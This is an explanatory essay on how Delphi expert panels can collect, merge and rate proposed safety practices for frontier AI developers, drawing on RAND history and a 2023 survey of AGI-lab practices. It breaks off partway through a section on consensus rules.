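# Delphi panels for identifying and ranking AI safety practices

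## What a Delphi panel is

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions in several rounds. The experts don't know who gave which answer, and they see a summary of the group's earlier answers before each new round. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, devised the method in the early 1950s to estimate military quantities that nobody could measure. Others have since used it to forecast technology, write clinical guidelines and plan public policy. In AI safety, it can turn scattered suggestions about what AI companies should do into one list with ratings.

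### Safety practices and the shortage of evidence

A safety practice is something an AI developer can do to reduce risk. For example, before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. It can protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, release the model to a small group of users first, or report serious incidents to a regulator. It can also commission a third-party model audit, in which an outside organisation examines the model and the developer's safety work and reports its findings. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

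Many of these practices have little outcome data. To learn whether audits prevent disasters, a researcher would have to compare many audited developers with many unaudited ones over a long period. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, those companies differ in many other ways, and the worst harms are rare or have never happened. Researchers can measure some narrower things, such as how many faults an auditor finds that the developer's own testers missed. Whether finding those faults makes a catastrophe less likely is still a matter of judgement, and developers and regulators have to set their rules before better evidence arrives. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the Delphi method as an aid to policymakers who have uncertain and incomplete information.

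In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Norman Dalkey, one of the method's inventors, divided the material that goes into decisions into three kinds: knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has almost none; and opinion, which has some basis but not enough confirmation to count as knowledge. Most claims about what a safety practice achieves are opinion in this sense, and a few are probably speculation. Asking more experts does not turn an opinion into knowledge, and Dalkey cautioned that any given opinion has a reasonable chance of being false.

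Dalkey recommended the Delphi method as a quick way to "cream the tops of the heads" of knowledgeable people, and it takes each panellist less effort than writing a paper or attending a conference. It is slower for the organisers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round study at three to four months, which is much less than the years needed for outcome data but longer than the interval between some model releases.

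### Origin at RAND

The name comes from Project Delphi, RAND's internal title for a series of experiments on using experts. In the first, Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer asked seven people to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose the best system of US industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. The seven were four economists, a physical vulnerability specialist, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. They filled in five questionnaires, roughly one a week, and the organisers interviewed them after the first and third.

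The experts' first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), an account by a RAND colleague, reports that the ratio between the largest and smallest estimates fell from about 100 to 1 in the first round to about 3 to 1 in the last. The experts' choices of targets still differed widely, and the steel industry was the only target they all chose. Nobody could check the final estimates, so the narrower range was no evidence that they were right.

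The work remained secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which Khodyakov (2023) lists as the first journal article on the method. A year later, a study by Theodore Gordon and Helmer made Delphi known outside defence. They asked six panels about the coming decades in science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. The method then spread into industry, government and especially medicine. In *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) counted 19,831 articles about Delphi or using it, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. But Sackman (1974) argued in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had put its principles on a scientific footing.

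### The four features

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) name four features that a procedure must have to count as a Delphi: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Dalkey listed three, because he treated the rounds and the feedback as one feature. Each feature addresses a known weakness of committees that meet in person.

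Anonymity means that panellists answer a questionnaire in private. They may know who else is on the panel, but not who gave which answer. Dalkey saw this as a way to limit the effect of dominant individuals. The person who talks most has a large influence on a meeting, but Dalkey saw very little correlation between how hard people press a point and how much they know. In a meeting about audits, a famous laboratory director could easily sway the group more than a junior auditor who has carried one out.

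People are reluctant to drop a position they have defended in front of colleagues. Delphi panellists re-rate items in private over repeated rounds, so they can change their minds without losing face.

Between rounds, the organisers send panellists controlled feedback, which summarises the ratings and, in better designs, the reasons for them. This replaces open discussion, much of which Dalkey considered "noise", meaning talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group and does little to solve the problem. The summary also covers every panellist's answer, not only those of the most vocal. However, the experts must rely on the organisers to convey each other's views. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, the standard early handbook, list poor summaries among the common reasons a Delphi fails. They also list ignoring disagreement, which can lead dissenters to drop out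 and leave an artificial consensus.

The last feature is a statistical summary, usually the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Dalkey meant it to relieve the pressure to conform, which the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown could distort individual judgement. Panellists can still disagree widely when the median is calculated, whereas a committee that must sign one text has to persuade its dissenters. Organisers who also want to declare that the panel agrees need a consensus rule, a numerical test such as a minimum share of high ratings.

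Brown follows one question, simplified from the 1964 study, through a full exercise: what will the world population be in the year 2000?

1. Each panellist gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The organisers report the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. Panellists revise if they wish and give their reasons. Those with low estimates pointed to better birth control, for instance, and those with high estimates to medical advances that would cut death rates.
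3. Panellists see the new figures with a summary of the reasons on both sides, and explain which arguments fail to convince them.
4. They read these counter-arguments and give a final estimate. The median of the final estimates becomes the group's answer.

A simple proof supports using the median in the last step. Suppose the true value *T* lies above the median *M*. Everyone who answered *M* or less is then at least as far from *T* as *M* is, and those people make up at least half the panel. The same argument works in reverse if *T* lies below *M*. The median is therefore at least as close to the truth as half of the panellists, however the answers are spread. An organiser who cannot tell the better experts from the worse ones thus has at least an even chance of doing as well with the median as with one expert picked at random. Dalkey rightly called this a very weak statement, because a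 group holds at least as much misinformation as any of its members. The guarantee also covers only the pooling of answers, so experiments are needed to test whether feedback and further rounds improve the result.

The argument also depends on there being a true value, *T*. "Developers should commission third-party audits" does not have a true value in the same sense as world population in 2000, because it combines a factual estimate (how much would audits reduce risk?) with a value judgement (is that worth the cost and delay?). Dalkey thought that value judgements tend to be much vaguer than factual statements and closer to the speculative end of the scale, and the experiments in the 1969 report used factual questions. The median rating for a safety practice therefore describes where expert opinion lies, rather than estimating a quantity that someone could later look up.

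### Variants

Organisers have adapted the method to different purposes, and four versions matter for safety practices.

In a classic forecasting Delphi, panellists estimate when something will happen or how large a quantity will be. In the textbook form, the first round is an open one in which panellists say which developments matter, and the organisers turn their answers into a structured questionnaire. Gordon and Helmer's panels worked this way. Their panellists first suggested future developments, then estimated the year by which each had an even chance of occurring.

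A ranking-type Delphi produces a list of priorities. Panellists propose candidates, narrow them down to the most important and rank those. Okoli and Pawlowski (2004) note in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool* that Delphi is popular in information systems research for identifying and prioritising issues for managers.

Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 and reported on it in 1970. Unlike earlier versions, it does not have consensus as its main goal. Turoff held that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees", and wanted the panel to bring out the strongest opposing views for a decision-maker to weigh. Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for confidence that it is valid. They may decline to judge, but the scales have no neutral point, because a neutral answer adds little to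 a debate. Turoff also wanted the design to distinguish disagreements caused by uncertainty from those caused by conflicting interests. For example, two panellists may both reject compulsory audits, one because auditors seem unlikely to find anything and the other because an audit could expose trade secrets. Better evidence about what audits find might change the first panellist's mind, but probably not the second's.

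In a modified Delphi, the panel starts from a prepared list, which the organisers may draw from published work or an earlier survey. Rowe and Wright observe that a structured first round is the most common arrangement because it is simpler for everyone. However, a practice missing from the list may never get a rating. Linstone and Turoff warned against organisers specifying so much in advance that the panel cannot contribute other perspectives. Rowe and Wright found that researchers had paid little attention to open first rounds, so it is uncertain how much an open round adds.

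Applied to third-party model audits, the four versions lead to quite different questionnaires.

| Variant | Opening question | Later rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | By what year is there an even chance that outside auditors will examine every frontier model before release? | Panellists see the median year and the spread, then estimate again | A median year and a range |
| Ranking-type | Which practices would do most to reduce risk from frontier models? | Panellists shorten the list, then rank what remains | The rank of audits, if anyone proposed them and they survived the cut |
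| Policy | Should audits be compulsory, voluntary or neither, and why? | Panellists rate the options and the arguments for each | The main positions, with the reasons behind them |
| Modified | How far do you agree that developers should commission an audit before release? | Panellists see the group's ratings and comments, then re-rate | A rating, and a verdict under the consensus rule |

### Surveys, workshops and grading panels

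People use the word "Delphi" loosely. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, list anonymous input, repeated rounds, structured feedback and statistical aggregation as the method's defining features, yet describe two of their own studies as "single-round Delphi". Linstone and Turoff refused on principle to fix a narrow definition and called Delphi a method for structuring group communication. That definition would cover many methods, but they still expected participants to get some feedback and some chance to revise their views.

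In a single-round survey, each person answers once and sees no one else's answers. If 90 per cent of respondents support audits, the organisers learn what those people thought when they answered, but not how many would still support audits after reading the best objection to them. A survey can also collect suggestions in free text, but no one rates these unless the organisers send them back to the respondents. These limits matter in AI safety because much of the best-known evidence on frontier practices comes from single-round surveys.

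Workshop participants can hear each other's objections and agree on the spot what a term like "third-party" means. But loud participants can dominate a workshop, and people take positions publicly, both of which Delphi was designed to avoid. Some methods combine elements of both. In the nominal group technique, participants discuss the question aloud but make their final judgements alone. Rowe and Wright found no compelling evidence that this gives more accurate answers than a standard Delphi. Turoff saw the policy Delphi as preparation for a meeting, with ten to fifty people setting out the options and arguments before a small committee drafted the policy.

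A panel that grades companies judges what each developer has done, while a Delphi panel on safety practices judges what developers in general should do. On audits, for example, graders would ask whether a company let outsiders examine its latest model and how much access it gave them, whereas the Delphi panel would ask whether developers should allow such audits. A company can earn a high grade for a practice that experts consider nearly useless, and the practice experts rate highest may be one that no company follows. Graders could work in anonymous rounds with feedback, which would make their panel a Delphi too, but they would still be judging companies, so their grades could not replace a rating of the practices.

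## Collecting suggestions and merging them into one list

The organisers of a panel shape its result before anyone rates an item, because they decide what to ask, which suggestions mean the same thing and how to word the items. Schmidt (1997) set out a method for ranking-type Delphis because information systems researchers often used them without a definitive one. Okoli and Pawlowski added detail to this method in a plan for a study of e-commerce in sub-Saharan Africa. In their plan, the experts check how the organisers have merged their suggestions before they narrow the list down and rank it.

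A single-round survey on AI safety produced a useful set of suggestions to try this on. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the labs are mostly frontier AI developers. They also asked which practices were missing, and the respondents suggested 50 more.

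### The open question

In Okoli and Pawlowski's procedure, the organisers ask each expert for at least six factors, in any order, with two or three sentences on why each one matters. These reasons later help the organisers judge whether two similar answers mean the same thing. Suppose two experts write "outside audits". One wants auditors to find dangerous capabilities that the developer missed, which requires deep access to the model. The other wants the public to have grounds for trusting the developer, which requires a published report. Without the reasons, the organisers would count these as one suggestion from two people.

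Under the plan, academics, business people, officials and charity staff form one group at this stage, although they later rank the factors in separate panels. Okoli and Pawlowski cite research finding that mixed groups are more creative than uniform ones, and creativity matters more for proposing ideas than for judging them.

The wording of a question affects how much editing the answers need. Alarabiat and Ramos (2019), in *The Delphi Method in Information Systems Research (2004-2017)*, note that open questions can produce broad or ambiguous statements, while closed ones can make the answers much less rich. Panellists asked "What should AI developers do to reduce risk?" may answer "be transparent", which nobody can rate until someone decides what it means. Organisers could keep the question open but ask for a specific action, when the developer should take it and which risk it would reduce,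 so that they have less to guess.

### Splitting, grouping and rewording

Some answers contain two proposals. For example, one respondent to the 2023 survey suggested that labs should "track and report on" their models' ability to automate AI research. A panellist might want labs to track this ability but keep the results private to avoid encouraging rivals, so the organisers should split the suggestion into one item on tracking and one on reporting.

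Two suggestions should stay separate if a developer could carry out one without the other, because experts can reasonably disagree about them. For example, one respondent wanted labs to register large training runs in advance, and another wanted them to tell other labs about their computing clusters and training plans. Both proposals involve disclosing plans, but a lab could register its training runs with a government without telling its competitors.

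Okoli and Pawlowski are more cautious about merging than this test requires. Their organisers remove exact duplicates, make the terminology consistent, record how many experts suggested each factor and sort the factors into categories only to make the list easier to read. Sorting leaves every item intact, so readers can ignore the categories, whereas merging replaces the experts' words with the organisers' own.

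It helps if more than one person decides how to merge the suggestions. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example from a Delphi on choosing pain relief for injured patients. An independent administrator grouped the experts' free-text answers by theme, and the panel's co-chairs then checked, revised and consolidated the groups.

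Next, the organisers put the items into a common form. Schuett and colleagues edited all 50 suggestions to begin "AGI labs should", like the statements in their survey. A common form makes items easier to compare and hides clues to who wrote them, but it can also remove signs of how strongly a person meant something. Those differences in strength can affect how people rate an item. One of the survey's original statements said that labs should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an interface that the lab controls, while the others said simply that labs should do something. The researchers suspected that the softer wording had raised agreement with that statement.

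Unfamiliar terms need definitions too. Schuett and colleagues found that about a quarter of their respondents answered "I don't know" to a statement on enterprise risk management, and concluded that they should have described the concept more accessibly. Okoli and Pawlowski give panellists a one-sentence explanation of each factor and a glossary drawn from the experts' own answers. Logullo and colleagues cite a Delphi panel that took a more thorough approach, spending several rounds agreeing on what the items meant before turning to the main question.

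### Checking the wording and keeping a record

In Okoli and Pawlowski's second questionnaire, each expert receives the merged list and an exact copy of their own first answers. The experts check that the organisers have understood their answers and put their factors in a sensible category, and they can add factors they did not think of earlier. Okoli and Pawlowski quote Schmidt's view that organisers who skip this step have "no basis to claim that a valid, consolidated list has been produced".

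To check a reworded suggestion with the person who made it, the organisers must know who that person is, as they normally do in a Delphi. The 2023 survey gave its respondents stronger protection by collecting their views separately from their names, so the researchers could not do this. They could still have sent everyone the whole list and asked them to anonymously report any errors in their own suggestions, but that would have required another questionnaire, which the single-round design did not include.

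The organisers also need a record linking each raw suggestion to its final item. A simple way to do this is to number every suggestion and log each split, merger, rewording and deletion, with the reason and date. Readers can then see what happened to any suggestion and undo a merger they disagree with.

*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for reporting consensus studies in health research. Researchers who follow it describe how they processed free-text answers and whether a steering committee took part in the panel's decisions. They also list every item they modified or removed, with the reason and the stage of the study. The checklist does not cover how to design a study. Gattrell and colleagues intended it only for health research, but these requirements do not depend on the subject being medical.

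They developed the checklist with their own Delphi panel and published a record of how its items changed. They started with 56 candidates from a systematic review, and their steering committee proposed nine more. The committee voted on these and edited them, then sent 41 items to the panel. Panellists proposed seven more in the first round and the organisers combined two items into one, which left 47 for the second. Whenever an edit changed an item's meaning, the organisers treated the result as a new item, and they gave panellists a table of the wording changes. An AI safety panel would do well to copy the rule about new items, because otherwise a rating of the old wording can end up attached to an item with a different meaning.

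### Starting from documents

The prepared list for a modified Delphi can come from published documents. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues used 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, research reports and proposed legislation. They extracted every action that would reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk from AI, and kept the original wording where they could. They did this by hand because the language models they tried sometimes invented, combined or omitted entries. This produced a database of 831 mitigations.

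To organise it, they grouped the entries from four of the documents into categories, tested the categories on further material and revised them three times. They ended with four broad categories and 23 subcategories. Sixteen entries, including "safety-first culture" and "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

Saeri and colleagues call the 831 mitigations distinct, but the counts from the 13 documents add up to exactly 831, so they sorted the entries without merging practices that appear in more than one document. The subcategory for testing and auditing has 127 entries from 12 documents, and many of these probably describe the same few practices. A panel could not use such a list as it stands. Respondents to the 2023 survey took a median of 11 minutes to respond to up to 50 statements, and at that pace 831 entries would take about three hours per round.

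Starting from documents lets anyone check an entry against its source, which is impossible when the raw suggestions are confidential. Documents also tend to give more context than a one-line survey answer, and seven of the 13 explicitly link their mitigations to particular risks. But there is no way to ask follow-up questions about an ambiguous term such as "red teaming", which Saeri and colleagues found was widely used by different people for different activities.

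Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against treating how often a practice appears as a measure of its importance. Two government publications, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from a UK ministry, supplied 373 of the 831 entries (45 per cent), while a Californian bill on frontier models supplied ten. Much of that difference presumably reflects how finely the authors divided their advice. The sources also aren't independent. One of the 13 is the 2023 survey paper, whose statements came partly from earlier literature and from what labs were already doing. A practice can therefore recur because authors copied each other.

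Experts can suggest practices that rarely appear in official documents. One respondent to the 2023 survey wanted labs to prepare for the possibility that AI systems are sentient or deserve moral consideration, and none of the 23 subcategory descriptions mentions this. Experts can also describe practices that a company uses but has never published.

The two approaches work well together, but the order matters. In another of Logullo and colleagues' examples, doctors and other participants were designing a way to measure the quality of online medical consultations. They spent 15 minutes writing down their own ideas and then shared them before seeing a summary of the literature, so that the summary would not bias their suggestions. Respondents to the 2023 survey instead saw a prepared list and then named what was missing. A prepared list saves people from repeating the obvious, but this one may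 also have fixed respondents' idea of what a safety practice looks like. For a new panel, it would probably be better to ask the open question first and then add any unmentioned practices from documents.

### Six suggestions merged by hand

Schuett and colleagues described the 50 suggestions as unique, though they noted that some were slight variations or elaborations of statements already in the survey. Six of the suggestions illustrate most of the decisions an organiser faces:

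- Suggestion 11 asks labs to generate realistic catastrophic risk models for advanced AI, which means working out in detail how the technology could cause a disaster.
- Suggestion 14 asks for the same thing and adds that labs might publish the models or use them to raise awareness.
- Suggestion 16 asks labs to register large training runs in advance, giving the computing power, the data and the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training).
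- Suggestion 22 asks for independent safety and ethics advisory boards "to help with certain decisions".
- Suggestion 23 asks for internal review boards and gives no further detail.
- Suggestion 31 says that labs should be subject to mandatory interpretability standards. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

The resulting items keep the survey's term "AGI labs", because "AI developers" would extend the duties to many more companies.

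| Source | Resulting item | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and part of 14 | A. AGI labs should produce realistic models of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. | Merged |
| Rest of 14 | B. AGI labs should publish their models of catastrophic risk. | Split off |
| 16 | C. When AGI labs register a large training run in advance, they should state the computing power, the data and the number of parameters. | Attached to an existing statement |
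| 22 | D. AGI labs should have an independent board that advises on the safety and ethics of major decisions. | Reworded |
| 23 | E. AGI labs should have an internal board that reviews major decisions for safety and ethics. | Reworded, with a purpose added |
| 31 | F. Regulators should require AGI labs to meet interpretability standards. | Moved to a separate list for regulators |

Suggestion 11 and the opening of suggestion 14 are easy to merge into item A because they use almost the same words and a lab could not do one without the other. Publication needs its own item, B, because a detailed account of how to cause a catastrophe might help someone who wants to cause one. The split loses the word "potentially", which suggests that the respondent was unsure about publication. It also leaves out the aim of raising awareness, which a lab could pursue by briefing officials privately, so item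 B is narrower than the original idea.

**Item C.** The survey already contained a statement that labs should register training runs above a certain size "with an appropriate state actor". Suggestion 16 adds what the registration should contain. Adding those details to the existing statement would shorten the list, but it would also change the statement's meaning, and the 2023 ratings would no longer apply. Item C therefore covers the details separately and leaves the old statement unchanged. This assumes that the respondent had the same kind of register in mind, but suggestion 16 does not mention a state actor, and the respondent might have meant a public register. Item C also keeps the three details together as parts of one form, so a panellist who would disclose the computing power but not the data can explain that only in a comment.

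**Items D and E.** The two boards are separate items, rather than one item on "oversight boards", because a lab could have either without the other and they address different worries. Outsiders may be freer to criticise a profitable release, while insiders know more about the model and can step in earlier. Separate items let panellists favour one board over the other, but wording them took some guesswork. "Certain decisions" became "major decisions", and suggestion 23 doesn't specify what the internal board would review. The respondents might even have been thinking of institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. The two people who proposed an internal review board may not have meant the same thing, and only the check with the proposers could settle what each had in mind.

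Suggestion 31 calls for a mandatory interpretability standard. Although it shares the common opening "AGI labs should", it is a demand on regulators, because labs cannot make a standard mandatory. Moving it to a separate list makes clear who would have to act, but also removes it from any ranking of what labs should do. A version in which labs adopt the standard voluntarily would fit the main list, but the organisers should not add it in the respondent's name, because the respondent may have thought voluntary standards were worthless. Suggestion 35, that labs should "be forced" to build systems from several models of limited size, needs the same treatment.

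The six suggestions have thus become six items. Only one pair contained a true duplicate. Removing it shortened the list by one, but the longer suggestion also contained a separate proposal, which became its own item.

### The organisers' power over the result

Each of these choices can change which practices a panel appears to support. Suppose items A and B had stayed together as "labs should produce and publish models of catastrophic risk". On a panel of 20, 18 people want labs to produce the models, and eight of those also want labs to publish them. The eight agree with the combined item, and the two who oppose the models disagree. The other ten support only half of it, so neither answer is accurate for them. Recorded agreement could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent, depending on how those ten read the item. If the consensus rule required 75 per cent, the item could pass or fail without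 anyone changing their mind about either practice.

Broad items are especially likely to hide disagreement about methods. Several respondents to the 2023 survey wanted labs to balance profit against benefit to society. The published list separates different ways to do this, including a governance structure that permits the trade-off, a board with a mandate to put society first, and protection from lawsuits for doing so. An item saying that labs "should balance profit and social benefit" would probably win wide agreement but give a company almost no guidance.

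Leaving similar suggestions unmerged can split the vote when panellists have a limited number of choices. Okoli and Pawlowski keep the factors that more than half of a panel selects. Suppose 12 of 20 panellists want some kind of safety board but have room for only one, and seven choose the advisory board while five choose the review board. Neither reaches the 11 votes it needs, so both are dropped, although a combined item would have passed. Okoli and Pawlowski reduce this risk by letting panellists select as many factors as they like, with a minimum of ten. Rating each item separately also avoids the problem, because a panellist can give both boards a high score, but it makes the questionnaire longer, and Okoli and Pawlowski want no questionnaire to take more than 30 minutes.

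Practices that only one person proposed are the easiest to lose, because an organiser with too many suggestions might keep only those that at least two people made. In the 2023 survey, that rule would have kept only two specific practices out of 50. These were the internal review board and a merge-and-assist clause, which is a promise to stop competing with a responsible rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. The rule would have removed whistleblower protection, which only one respondent suggested but seven of the 13 documents in the MIT scan cover. How many people propose a practice mostly depends on what comes to mind at the end of a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence of how many would support the practice if they saw it. Okoli and Pawlowski record the number but still ask the experts about every factor.

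Merging can also hide a suggestion inside a broader item. If organisers merged the proposal about AI sentience into "labs should have ethical principles", the list would still technically cover it, but panellists would not know that they were rating it.

Organisers can overrule the panel after the ratings are in. In the ACCORD study, an item on describing the role of patients and the public reached 88 per cent agreement in the first round but then fell to 73 and 76 per cent, below the required 80. The steering committee voted unanimously to restore it because they considered patient involvement essential in many consensus studies. The committee also merged three overlapping items into two and another two into one. With these changes, the 36 items the panel had approved became a checklist of 35. Gattrell and colleagues see the separation of committee and panel as a possible strength, because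 the item might otherwise have been lost. One could equally say that a committee with strong views got the item it wanted. The researchers published the votes and their reasons, which lets readers judge the decision for themselves.

### What became of the 50 suggestions

The 2023 survey produced no ratings for the 50 suggestions. The researchers held a workshop with 21 attendees on 5 May 2023, but the survey stayed open until 8 May, so the list of suggestions was not yet complete. They report that attendees discussed research questions and obstacles to best practices. They thought the suggestions showed that their original 50 practices were not enough for good governance, and proposed that later studies with larger and more systematic samples could include the suggestions.

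It is unclear whether any study has done so. The MIT scan includes 51 entries from the survey paper, one more than the number of statements that respondents rated, but Saeri and colleagues do not say whether any of them came from the suggestions. Some of the same ideas appear elsewhere in the scan. Besides whistleblower protection, one respondent had asked labs to disclose their environmental impact, and the scan has a subcategory for that topic with 11 entries from five documents. Other authors therefore thought of similar practices, but they may not have taken them from the survey. The scan also does not assess how effective the practices are, so an entry in it is no substitute for a rating.

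Schuett and colleagues rephrased all 50 suggestions before publishing them and withheld the original text to protect the respondents' identities. Another team could put the published list to a panel and record every change it made, but it could not check whether the two respondents behind "internal review boards" wrote those words. The original researchers could check if they still have the answers, and a new study could avoid the problem by asking its own panel the open question again.

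## Rating the list, giving feedback and rating it again

Before panellists rate the list, the organisers have to decide what to ask about each item, what counts as agreement, what panellists will see between rounds and when to stop. If they leave these decisions until the ratings are in, they can pick whichever rule gives the result they hoped for, perhaps without noticing.

### What to ask about each practice

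The 2023 survey asked how much people agreed that labs should follow each practice. Each answer mixes judgements of fact and value, and asking about these separately shows whether people disagree about facts, values or both. Khodyakov and colleagues advise asking the same questions about every item so that readers can compare the items.

The table shows fictional ratings, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for three practices on seven criteria. The practices are pausing the training of more powerful models until an outside body approves it, publishing a safety framework (a developer's policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks), and examining a model's internal workings for signs that it is deceiving people.

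| Criterion | Question | Pause | Framework | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Should developers do this? | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Importance | How much does it matter for safety? | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Effectiveness | How much would it reduce risk if developers did it properly? | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Technical feasibility | Can developers do it with present methods? | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Political feasibility | Would companies and governments accept it? | 1 | 5 | 4 |
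| Desirability | Would it be good if it happened, costs included? | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tractability | How much would extra effort improve it or spread its use? | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Stopping a training run is technically easy, but companies would lose money and governments might fear falling behind their rivals. Few people would object to examining a model's internals, but the methods are still unreliable. The safety framework ties for first place on agreement but comes last on effectiveness, because these imaginary panellists doubt that a published policy does much by itself.

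Importance is the vaguest of the seven criteria. A practice might seem important because it addresses the worst risk, because other practices depend on it or because too few developers follow it. A question about effectiveness can be more exact if it names the risk and the comparison: "How much would this reduce the chance that someone uses the model to build a biological weapon, compared with what developers do now?" That question is purely factual, unlike one about desirability. Tractability, which is easily confused with feasibility, concerns what further effort would achieve. For example, most frontier developers already have a safety framework, so publishing one is clearly feasible, but campaigning for more of them would change little.

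Real panels show similar gaps. In *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), 86 per cent of the European AI experts surveyed rated robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade as desirable or very desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely or very likely. Probability is at best a rough guide to political feasibility, because something can also be unlikely for technical reasons. *A model for shared decision-making with frail older patients* (van de Pol, Fluit and colleagues, 2017) reports 91 per cent agreement that its model was important and 76 per cent that it was feasible. Under an 80 per cent rule, the model would have passed on importance but not on feasibility.

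Panellists can also agree widely with a statement without ranking it among the most important. For *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (2007), Holey, Feeley and colleagues asked 12 panellists how far they agreed with eight statements, then had them rank the statements by importance. In the last round, 92 per cent agreed with one statement, but it ranked only fourth overall for importance, and individual panellists placed it anywhere from third to eighth.

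More criteria mean a longer questionnaire. At the pace of the 2023 survey, rating 50 practices on four scales would take about 44 minutes, well over the 30 that Okoli and Pawlowski allow. An AI safety panel that has time for only two questions about each practice should probably ask about effectiveness and feasibility. Readers can then apply their own values to decide what developers should do.

### Why "should" ratings bunch at the top

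People who join a panel on AI safety tend to favour more safety work, and most of the practices they propose sound sensible. Rating one practice highly doesn't limit the ratings a panellist can give the others, so they can give almost everything a 4 or a 5. Such ratings are good evidence of broad support, but they do little to help a company with 50 recommended practices and the staff for ten choose among them.

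Importance scales can have the same problem. Hepworth and Rowe (2018), in *Using Delphi methodology in the development of a new patient-reported outcome measure*, asked stroke survivors and clinicians to rate 62 possible questions about quality of life. The panel reached consensus to keep 56.5 per cent of them and to drop none, and the researchers concluded that they needed other methods to shorten the list. In their second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked which of five stages in an AI system's life the EU should prioritise most in regulation. The stages all scored between 72 and 77 out of a possible 95 points.

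Forced ranking prevents such ties by making panellists put the items in order. Ojanen and colleagues had used it in their first round, where citizen participation came last among the priorities for AI governance, although several respondents stressed it in their comments. The researchers suggest that experts prefer technical measures when they have to choose, perhaps because they doubt that participation is feasible. But respondents complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer and that many options deserved equal places, so the researchers dropped those questions. Some of the order in a forced ranking may therefore be arbitrary. Ranking also doesn't show how far apart the items are, since the top two may be almost equal and the third far behind.

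Best-worst choices are easier to make. Each panellist sees a small set of practices, picks the best and the worst, and then does the same with other sets. With four practices in a set, these two picks settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons, leaving open only the order of the middle two. A simple score for each practice is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

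A panellist who would give audits, capability tests, weight security and incident reporting a 5 each must now choose which matters most and which matters least. A panellist may choose a practice as worst without opposing it, and one practice would still come top even if every practice on the list were useless. The method also takes time, because showing each of 50 practices three times in sets of five requires 30 sets. It would probably work best on a shorter list of practices already rated highly for effectiveness, with the original ratings published alongside the results.

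### Rules for declaring consensus

Researchers often announce that a panel has reached consensus without first deciding what that means. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published in English between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The most common definition was percentage agreement, which 25 studies used, and the median threshold was 75 per cent. In 86 studies the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of these had set a threshold beforehand. In the other 44, the researchers may have seen the ratings before deciding how much agreement was enough.

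Percentage agreement has since become the standard choice in health research. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, found that 81 per cent of 287 studies from 2018 to 2021 used it, usually with a threshold of 70, 75 or 80 per cent. They included only studies that defined consensus, so their figures cannot show whether more researchers now define it. Even among these studies, 61 per cent did not make clear when the researchers had set the definition.

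For *m* panellists rating an item from 1 to 5, the usual formula is

percentage agreement = 100 × (number of ratings of 4 or 5) ÷ *m*

The effect of a percentage threshold for consensus depends on the rating scale. The panel in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which produced a reporting guideline for Delphi research, needed 75 per cent of its members to choose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for consensus. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that applied a 75 per cent threshold to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, although the number of points that counted as agreement also varied.

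The percentage agreement also depends on how organisers treat "don't know" answers. If eight of 12 panellists agree, two disagree and two don't know, agreement is 67 per cent of the whole panel but 80 per cent of those with an opinion. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend leaving out the "don't know" option, because panellists are experts and can revise a first guess later. That advice suits a narrow clinical question better than a list ranging from biological weapons to corporate boards, because few people know all those topics equally well. An AI safety panel should probably offer the option, report how many people chose it, and decide in advance whether to include them when calculating the percentage.

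Another type of rule uses the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings:

interquartile range = *Q*₃ − *Q*₁

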